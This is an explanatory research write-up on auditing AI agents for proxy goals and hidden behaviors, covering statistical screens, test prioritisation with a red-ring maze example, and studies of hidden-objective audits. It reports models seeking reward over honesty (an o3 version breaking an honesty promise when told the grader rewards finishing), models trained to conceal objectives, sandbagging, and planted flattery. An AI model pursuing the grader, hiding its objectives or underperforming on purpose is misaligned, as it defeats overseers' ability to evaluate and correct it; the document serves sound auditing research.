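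Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on 160 questions with a known difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, had to find a code in a set of linked tables. Some questions needed one lookup to get from a project to its code, and others needed three. The model answered 102 questions correctly, and JANUS confirmed six of ten features. The error rate was 65% on questions that needed three lookups and 7.5% on the rest. Four of the other confirmed features were combinations that included needing three lookups, so an auditor should treat these five as one candidate. The sixth feature, having the relevant rows near the ends of the tables, was associated with fewer errors, with an error rate of 22.5% compared with 50% otherwise.

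JANUS confirmed none of the features tested on two public benchmarks, 7 on MuSiQue and 41 on LongBench v2. The model made 66 errors on 150 MuSiQue questions and 59 on 115 LongBench v2 questions. The search program SliceLine still found a group of LongBench v2 questions with a 93% error rate, which could easily have been mistaken for a discovery.

A separate analysis of the LongBench data shows how selection can exaggerate a pattern. Of 34 features, 20 had a lift of at least 10 points in the discovery set. Only one had a larger lift than 95% of the decoys, and its lift shrank from 36 points in the discovery set to 5 in the holdout set.

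### Decoys compared with a standard test

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure confirmed the same six features at the same 10% level and none on the benchmarks. Repantis and colleagues measured false reports by shuffling the errors among the examples 50,000 times, so that any pattern either method reported was false. Both methods used the same holdout check. The table gives the chance of confirming at least one false pattern.

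| Data | JANUS | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 8.5% | 1.4% |

JANUS did worst on LongBench, probably because there were 41 real features and only 100 decoys. If all 141 lifts were independent and equally variable, the largest would belong to a real feature 41/141, or 29%, of the time. No decoy would then reach that feature's lift, so the estimated false share would be zero and the feature would pass. The measured chance of passing the discovery stage was 23%. Using 1,000 decoys lowered the chance of a confirmed false report from 8.4% to 3.7%, still higher than with Benjamini–Hochberg. An auditor who can calculate p-values therefore has little reason to use decoys, but the holdout check is worth keeping because it reduced false reports for both methods.

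### A failed screen does not clear a feature

*Statistical power* is the probability of detecting an effect that exists. Repantis and colleagues measured it by simulating data in which one feature raised the error rate from 40% by a known amount. Each row of the table uses the sample size and number of features from one of the audits.

| Audit | Detected if 5 points higher | 10 points higher | 15 points higher | Increase needed for about 80% detection |
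|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

A feature that raised the error rate from 40% to 55% would fail the screen more than 90% of the time. If a candidate has a 20% chance of being real, failing a screen with 10% power lowers that chance only to about 18%, while failing one with 80% power would lower it to about 5%. When a candidate fails the low-power screen, the auditor should lower its probability only slightly and keep it on the list.

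Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with evaluations that take few resources and moving to more intensive ones if the results are unclear or worrying. This works well for dangerous abilities, because a model that clearly fails a simplified hacking task is unlikely to succeed at a real one. A low-resource screen for confounds is less useful for ruling out candidates unless it has high statistical power. A positive result can still move a candidate up the list, as in the check that Ravuru and Srivastava run on existing examples before using edited ones.

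An auditor can estimate how much data the holdout check needs. Let e be the error rate without the feature, δ the true increase, m the smallest increase worth reporting and f the share of examples with the feature. For an 80% chance of passing the check, the approximate number of holdout examples is

n = 0.71 / (δ − m)² · [(e + δ)(1 − e − δ) / f + e(1 − e) / (1 − f)]

With e = 40%, m = 10 points and the feature in half of the examples, an increase of 20 points requires about 68 holdout examples and an increase of 15 points requires about 276. An increase below 10 points would usually fail with any number of examples. If only 2% of examples have the feature, even the 20-point increase requires about 870. The full audit would need more examples, because the discovery stage also uses data. An auditor with a level generator can avoid needing many of these examples by producing equal numbers of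 levels with and without the feature.

### Merging candidates

Candidates that would lead to the same decision often don't need separate tests. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) shows how many tests a search can waste by separating them. Suppose an agent pursues either the intended goal or one of 99 proxies, all equally likely, and every proxy calls for the same repair. Each available test reveals whether the agent pursues one particular goal. Testing for the intended goal is enough to decide whether to make the repair. A common strategy is to choose the test that should eliminate the most probability, but all 100 tests tie on that measure, so this strategy might take about 50 tests on average.

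Golovin and colleagues propose grouping the hypotheses by the decision they lead to and linking every two hypotheses in different groups. Each link's weight is the product of its two hypotheses' probabilities. A test cuts a link when it rules out at least one of the two. The auditor repeatedly chooses the test that is expected to cut the most weight per unit of cost. Golovin and colleagues prove that the expected total cost is at most 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the lowest possible, where p_min is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. If p_min is 1%, the factor is about 10, so the guarantee is loose.

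In the invented red-ring mazes, an auditor tabulated 10,000 levels and found five candidates, which fall into two groups according to the fix they call for. If the agent goes to the top-right cell, the lamp or the nearest object, the designers should vary where the generator puts things. If it goes to anything red or to any ring, they should add red squares and blue rings. Separating these two groups from each other and from the intended goal matters more than separating "red" from "ring", since those two call for the same fix.

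### Ranking the red-ring candidates

Ranking the candidates requires assumptions about deployment. Suppose that the ring and the lamp can be anywhere, a blue square is closer than the ring in 80% of mazes, other red things appear in 20% and other rings in 5%. Reaching the ring is worth 1. An agent that pursues the nearest object tries one object after another until it finds the ring, and the delay reduces that value by 0.3. An agent with any other proxy never reaches the ring when the proxy leads it somewhere else.

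| Candidate proxy | αC in training | Relative learnability | β | H | Hours to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the top-right cell | 0.02 | 2 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Go to the lamp | 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Go to the nearest object | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Go to the red thing | 0 | 2 | 0.20 | 1 | 4 |
| Go to the ring | 0 | 2 | 0.05 | 1 | 4 |

The learnability values are guesses, based on how readily agents in other mazes learned places, colors and shapes. The intended goal gets a 1.

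The auditor also has to decide how strongly training punishes a shortfall. One simple choice is to multiply learnability by

2^(−5αC/t)

where t is the shortfall at which agents in a similar environment stopped following a proxy. This factor is 1 for a proxy that loses nothing and about 0.03 for one that loses t. Its exact form is arbitrary. Dividing each result by the total, including the intended goal, gives the probabilities p.

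Abdel Sadek and colleagues found thresholds of about 10% and 1% of levels for ordinary training. If an agent loses nearly everything in those levels, the thresholds correspond to a t of about 0.10 and 0.01. The next table gives the results for both values of t. Priority is the expected loss per 1,000 deployment mazes for each hour of testing.

| Candidate proxy | p if t = 0.10 | Priority | p if t = 0.01 | Priority |
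|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the top-right cell | 15.7% | 150 | 0.04% | 0.4 |
| Go to the lamp | 2.8% | 26 | under 0.01% | under 0.1 |
| Go to the nearest object | 2.8% | 7 | under 0.01% | under 0.1 |
| Go to the red thing | 31.5% | 16 | 40.0% | 20 |
| Go to the ring | 31.5% | 4 | 40.0% | 5 |

With t = 0.10, the top-right cell ranks first by a wide margin, although the agent is twice as likely to have learned "red". With t = 0.01, training would almost certainly have removed the three proxies based on position, so "red" ranks first and "ring" second. Both values of t come from experiments with similar mazes, so an auditor should calculate the ranking with both.

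### Which shifts to run first

One shift can separate several candidates if each would send the agent to a different place. The auditor could move the ring to the bottom left, put the lamp at the bottom right, place a blue square near the start and leave the top-right cell empty. The agent's first destination would then show whether it was pursuing the corner, the lamp or the nearest object. If it headed for the red ring, it could be pursuing "red", "ring" or the intended goal.

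A second shift would separate those three. The auditor could leave the red ring in the top-right cell with the lamp, and put a red square and a blue ring on separate branches closer to the start. An agent that pursued anything red would go to the square, and one that pursued any ring would go to the blue ring. An agent that went past both to the red ring could be pursuing the intended goal, the corner or the lamp, so the auditor needs both shifts.

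If the first shift takes one hour, its combined priority is 183 when t = 0.10 and 0.4 when t = 0.01. The second shift takes four hours, and its combined priority is 20 when t = 0.10 and 25 when t = 0.01. If both values of t are equally likely, the averages are 91 and 22, so the auditor should move the ring and the lamp first and then add the new objects. The auditor should reverse this order only if they are more than about 87% sure that t is 0.01.

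Ranking the shifts by information alone would give a different order. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* uses mutual information to measure how well an experiment separates competing models of behavior. With t = 0.10, the first shift would provide 0.98 bits about the agent's goal and the second 1.72 bits, because "red" and "ring" are the most likely candidates. But mutual information doesn't account for the fact that confusing a ring with the red ring matters in only 5% of deployment mazes.

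The starting position also affects how much an episode reveals. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) looks for situations in which different goals call for different next actions. In a maze, this means starting the agent at a decision square, as in the regression on the maze agent's choices, but one where each candidate calls for a different turn.

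The auditor could also combine both shifts in one maze with six destinations, but the result would be harder to interpret if the agent responded to several features at once. *MiMu* (2025) reports that an image classifier relied less on the background when a watermark also predicted the label, so a feature's influence can depend on which others are present. A maze with many unfamiliar objects might also confuse the agent. After a combined test, the auditor should change the important features one at a time to check the explanation of the result.

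### Letting a program choose the tests

Computers may choose tests better than human experts do. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* describes a 2018 study in which experts in economics and behavioral science tried to design a game that would distinguish between competing models of behavior. Their design was more expensive and less informative than one chosen by computer.

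Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested a form of triage on a language-model agent that handled airline customers' requests. Using 824 recorded trials of 70 scenarios, they compared rules for choosing which scenario to run next. Their main rule multiplied a scenario's impact by an estimate of how likely the agent was to fail, and updated the estimate after every trial. With 50 trials, it found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that perfect foresight would have found, compared with 25% for dividing the trials equally. A much simpler rule, which usually chose the scenario with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate, found 82%.

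Most of the benefit therefore came from multiplying impact by likelihood, as the red-ring ranking does. But the impact scores ran from 1 for looking something up to 5 for an irreversible action, so the percentages depend on treating a failure in an irreversible action as exactly five times as bad as a failure in a lookup. Failures were also common, occurring at least once in 46 of the 70 scenarios. If they were much rarer, the first 50 trials would provide less information for the rule to use. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few trials should be considered unexamined rather than safe.

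*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to choosing decorrelation tests. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a reward function from an expert's behavior. The paper's method chooses the environment in which the expert's next demonstration should reveal the most. With 100 random mazes to choose from, it needed 20 demonstrations to learn a reward function as useful as one learned from 100 demonstrations spread evenly over the mazes. Choosing brought no benefit when every environment revealed the same thing.

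An auditor could use the trained agent as the expert. The method often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal, because the expert's wandering showed that it valued all the other squares equally. A maze with the ring walled off could also be informative in a test, even though it is no use as training evidence against a proxy, because an agent that still headed for the top-right corner would reveal a preference for that corner.

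The method assumes that the expert acts almost optimally and that its reward is a weighted sum of features the auditor has already listed. Villin and colleagues also prove that some error can remain no matter how many demonstrations are collected in the available environments. For example, more demonstrations in the original mazes would not resolve the ambiguity between "red" and "ring".

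## How can we tell what an audit has missed?

The ranking of the red-ring candidates leaves no probability for a goal that nobody listed, because the formula makes the probabilities of the five proxies and the intended goal add up to 100%. If there were a sixth proxy that never failed in training and was as easy to learn as "go to the red thing", the same formula with t = 0.10 would give it a 24% chance of being what the agent learned. Every other probability would fall by about a quarter.

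No search over a list of features can show that the list is complete, because the search covers only what is on it. A longer list has the same problem. Suppose a deployed agent will meet 20 kinds of level that never occurred in training. A goal may or may not call for the intended behavior in each kind, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible patterns of agreement with the intended goal. All of them fit the training data equally well, and only one matches the intended goal throughout. Most of the others correspond to absurd goals, such as "get the coin unless there are exactly 13 clouds". An auditor can reasonably ignore those because a network is unlikely to learn them, but this judgment depends on assumptions about inductive biases that the search can't confirm.

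Auditors can estimate how many features they have missed by comparing two separate searches, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team finds 20 confounded features, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's features, so if the searches are independent, it probably found about half of all the features. That puts the total at about 30, and the two teams together have found 25, leaving about 5 missed. In practice, features that are easy for one team to find are usually easy for the other, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out any features that neither team could have found.

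### Features that nobody computed or could name

Audits miss some easily measured features because nobody thinks of them. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-3-27B, a language model that had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, the model misstated the range of numbers the function returns. It made this mistake in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", but few auditors would have thought to list "parameter names that suggest a range" as a feature.

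Their system, CHIVE, found this cause by starting from behavior instead of features. It collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and a language model flags anything unexpected. An agent then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to find out what causes the behavior. One investigation costs about $1 to $2, so an auditor could run many investigations and count how many of the causes they find were already on the list.

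A robot that learns from demonstrations can have a similar gap. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot can't tell whether its distance from a laptop is unimportant or whether the person failed to show that it matters. The method identifies features whose importance is unclear from the demonstrations and asks for new demonstrations about them. This helps with features the robot already measures, but if the robot didn't measure its distance from the laptop, the method wouldn't lead it to ask about that distance.

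Other features may have no name. Karvonen and colleagues excluded cases in which tiny changes in wording altered the output for no apparent reason, such as when a story's main character became Anna instead of Sarah. They did not expect anyone to predict such effects from properties that people can currently describe. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) also cites research in which harmless-looking training data passed traits on to a model.

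An auditor can at least measure how much of the agent's behavior the named features fail to predict, as in the maze regression. But a small amount of unpredicted behavior is reassuring only for the kinds of level in the sample.

### A goal that fits any training data

The reward process itself belongs on the list of candidates for any agent capable of learning to pursue it. Such an agent might learn the goal "score well" or "satisfy the grader", where the grader is whatever assigns the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*, but only to the extent that a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The maze-running mouse probably has no such beliefs, but a language model can have them.

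The goal of pursuing whatever the grader rewards fits the training data no matter what features the data contain. An agent with this goal will get full reward in every level even if the designers vary the coin's position, color and shape. To separate this goal from the intended one, the designers would need a level in which the grader rewards something they don't want. But training on that level would reward this goal and penalize the intended one. The usual remedy for a confound is more varied training, which may therefore fail here, as Højmark and colleagues also argue.

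Friedl and colleagues prove a related result about agents that answer questions. Suppose an agent learns to judge whether code is correct, and a human engineer grades its answers. Even if every grade in training is right, the agent may learn to predict what the engineer would say instead of reporting what it believes. A training method that treats equally capable agents alike may produce this "evaluation simulator" if the engineer would misjudge some code outside the training data. If the engineer makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that is optimal in all situations is a simulator.

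The training record therefore can't distinguish an honest agent from a simulator, but an auditor can create cases where the truth is known and the grader would be wrong, such as by inserting a bug that the engineer would overlook. An honest agent that noticed the bug would report it, whereas a simulator would approve the code. An agent that merely failed to notice the bug would also approve it, so the auditor has to establish separately that the agent can find such bugs. The auditor also has to score the test against the known bug, because the original grader would miss it and mark approval as correct.

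Højmark and colleagues found a way to test for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on about 9,200 invented documents each, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer another. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and calculated

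Δ = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

where R₁ is how often the first copy writes code in a certain way after learning that the grader favors it and users don't, and R₂ is how often the second copy does so after learning the reverse. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. The documents have to describe both parties, because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing.

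Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, with no safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. When the documents said the opposite, it broke it 9% of the time. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so Δ rose from about 0.7 to 4.2 during training. This is strong evidence of reward-seeking in that task, but they warn that a model may behave differently elsewhere.

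### Planting a confound and hiding it from the auditors

Before using this method on o3, Højmark and colleagues tried it on three models that they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. The same approach can test a whole audit:

1. Build a confounded feature into the training data, and confirm that the trained agent relies on it.
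2. Train similar agents without the feature.
3. Give all the agents to auditors who don't know what the feature is or which agents rely on it.
4. Count how many planted features the auditors find and how many clean agents they wrongly flag.

Adebayo and colleagues used planted signals to test saliency maps. A test of auditors needs clean agents, which have no planted feature, because an auditor who flags every agent will catch all those that have one. It also needs enough planted features to measure the auditors' success rate precisely. If they find all 10 planted features, their true success rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence.

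Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a well-known contest of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They planted a version of "satisfy the grader" by training a language model to please reward models, partly with documents about what reward models prefer. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

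A follow-up study with AI agents as auditors provides evidence on the value of training data. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the same hidden objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their early guesses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. A tool for searching the training data and tools for inspecting the network were key to the agents' success. This result may not apply to the human teams. The developers had also used this contest while building the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

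*AuditBench* extends the test to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviors, such as flattery and inventing citations, in four ways and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is generous, since a real auditor would have to test all ten. The table gives success rates for some of the tools.

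| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus changes to the model's activations meant to make it honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus many varied openings that the model's answer had to continue | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus many samples of the model writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many samples of the model continuing plain text | 58.0% |

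None of the tools searched the training data, but the best ones may partly substitute for such a search by getting the model to produce text similar to that data. One model gave researchers at Anthropic only positive feedback. When it had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked there, which gave the agent the clue it needed.

Success depended heavily on how researchers had planted the behavior. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model, which had learned its behavior from documents describing it, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing. On the hardest type, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark with only one type of model could create false confidence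 in tools that fail on harder ones.

Contests that include clean models have had very different results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to identify which of five models hid some of their abilities. The team classified only one model correctly in the first round, when it wrongly flagged all three clean models, and it classified two correctly in the second. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), a person working with an automated agent classified all five models correctly. The agent alone identified only one of the three models with planted behavior, even though nobody had trained them to hide it.

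### How well do planted cases represent natural ones?

Auditors who find most planted behaviors may do much worse on natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a model's activations and had helped auditors find planted behaviors. They asked a language model to predict whether a certain edit to a prompt would change another model's naturally occurring behavior. Its predictions were no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone.

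Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behavior often stands out because it shows up in the activations as a concept unrelated to the prompt. The cause of a natural behavior is usually something in the prompt, and the auditor has to discover that it matters. Confounded features are more like the natural case. The top-right corner of a maze is always visible, but it is hard to establish that the agent is heading for it. The link between cause and behavior appeared explicitly in one tool's output in only 0.6% of the cases where there was a link. The test did not allow the predictor to edit prompts itself, so the result is evidence against relying on these tools alone, but not against audits that include experiments.

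Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) also found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that planted behaviors can be unrealistically easy to detect. They trained 61 models using seven methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same planted behavior showed it about equally often. How well inspection tools worked still varied greatly with the training method. Behaviors were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed them into a model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural confound arises.

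Planting can also make a behavior unrealistically hard to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to decide whether to buy a car according to a hidden rule. Training on one-word answers had damaged some of these models so badly that they gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. A tool that translates activations into words was also tested on 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, and it worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Taylor and colleagues add that deliberately planted behaviors may be harder to detect than accidental ones. The success rate on planted cases could therefore be higher or lower than the rate on natural ones.

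More realistic planted cases would help. Wang, Bau and Wallace trained medical models to use shortcuts such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman. They checked each shortcut with sets of cases that differed only in whether its feature was present. But somebody thought of these features and could name them. To test whether an audit can find features without names, designers could plant one such as the output of a small random network that takes the wall layout as input.

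### Does an incomplete list still help?

Designers can reply that an audit can be useful without finding every confound. For example, varying the coin's position in a few CoinRun levels helped, even though nobody had ruled out other confounds.

The red-ring example supports this reply but also shows how an incomplete list can mislead. Suppose the sixth, unlisted proxy exists. With t = 0.10, the agent initially has a 12% chance of having learned the intended goal. If the designers changed the generator to eliminate all five listed proxies and retrained the agent, that chance would nearly triple, to 33%. But someone who calculated the probability from the list alone would get 100%, because no listed proxies would remain.

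That false assurance could outweigh the benefit if it led people to use the agent more widely or supervise it less. For example, if the repairs removed 60% of the expected harm per use but people then used the agent three times as often, total expected harm would rise by 20%.
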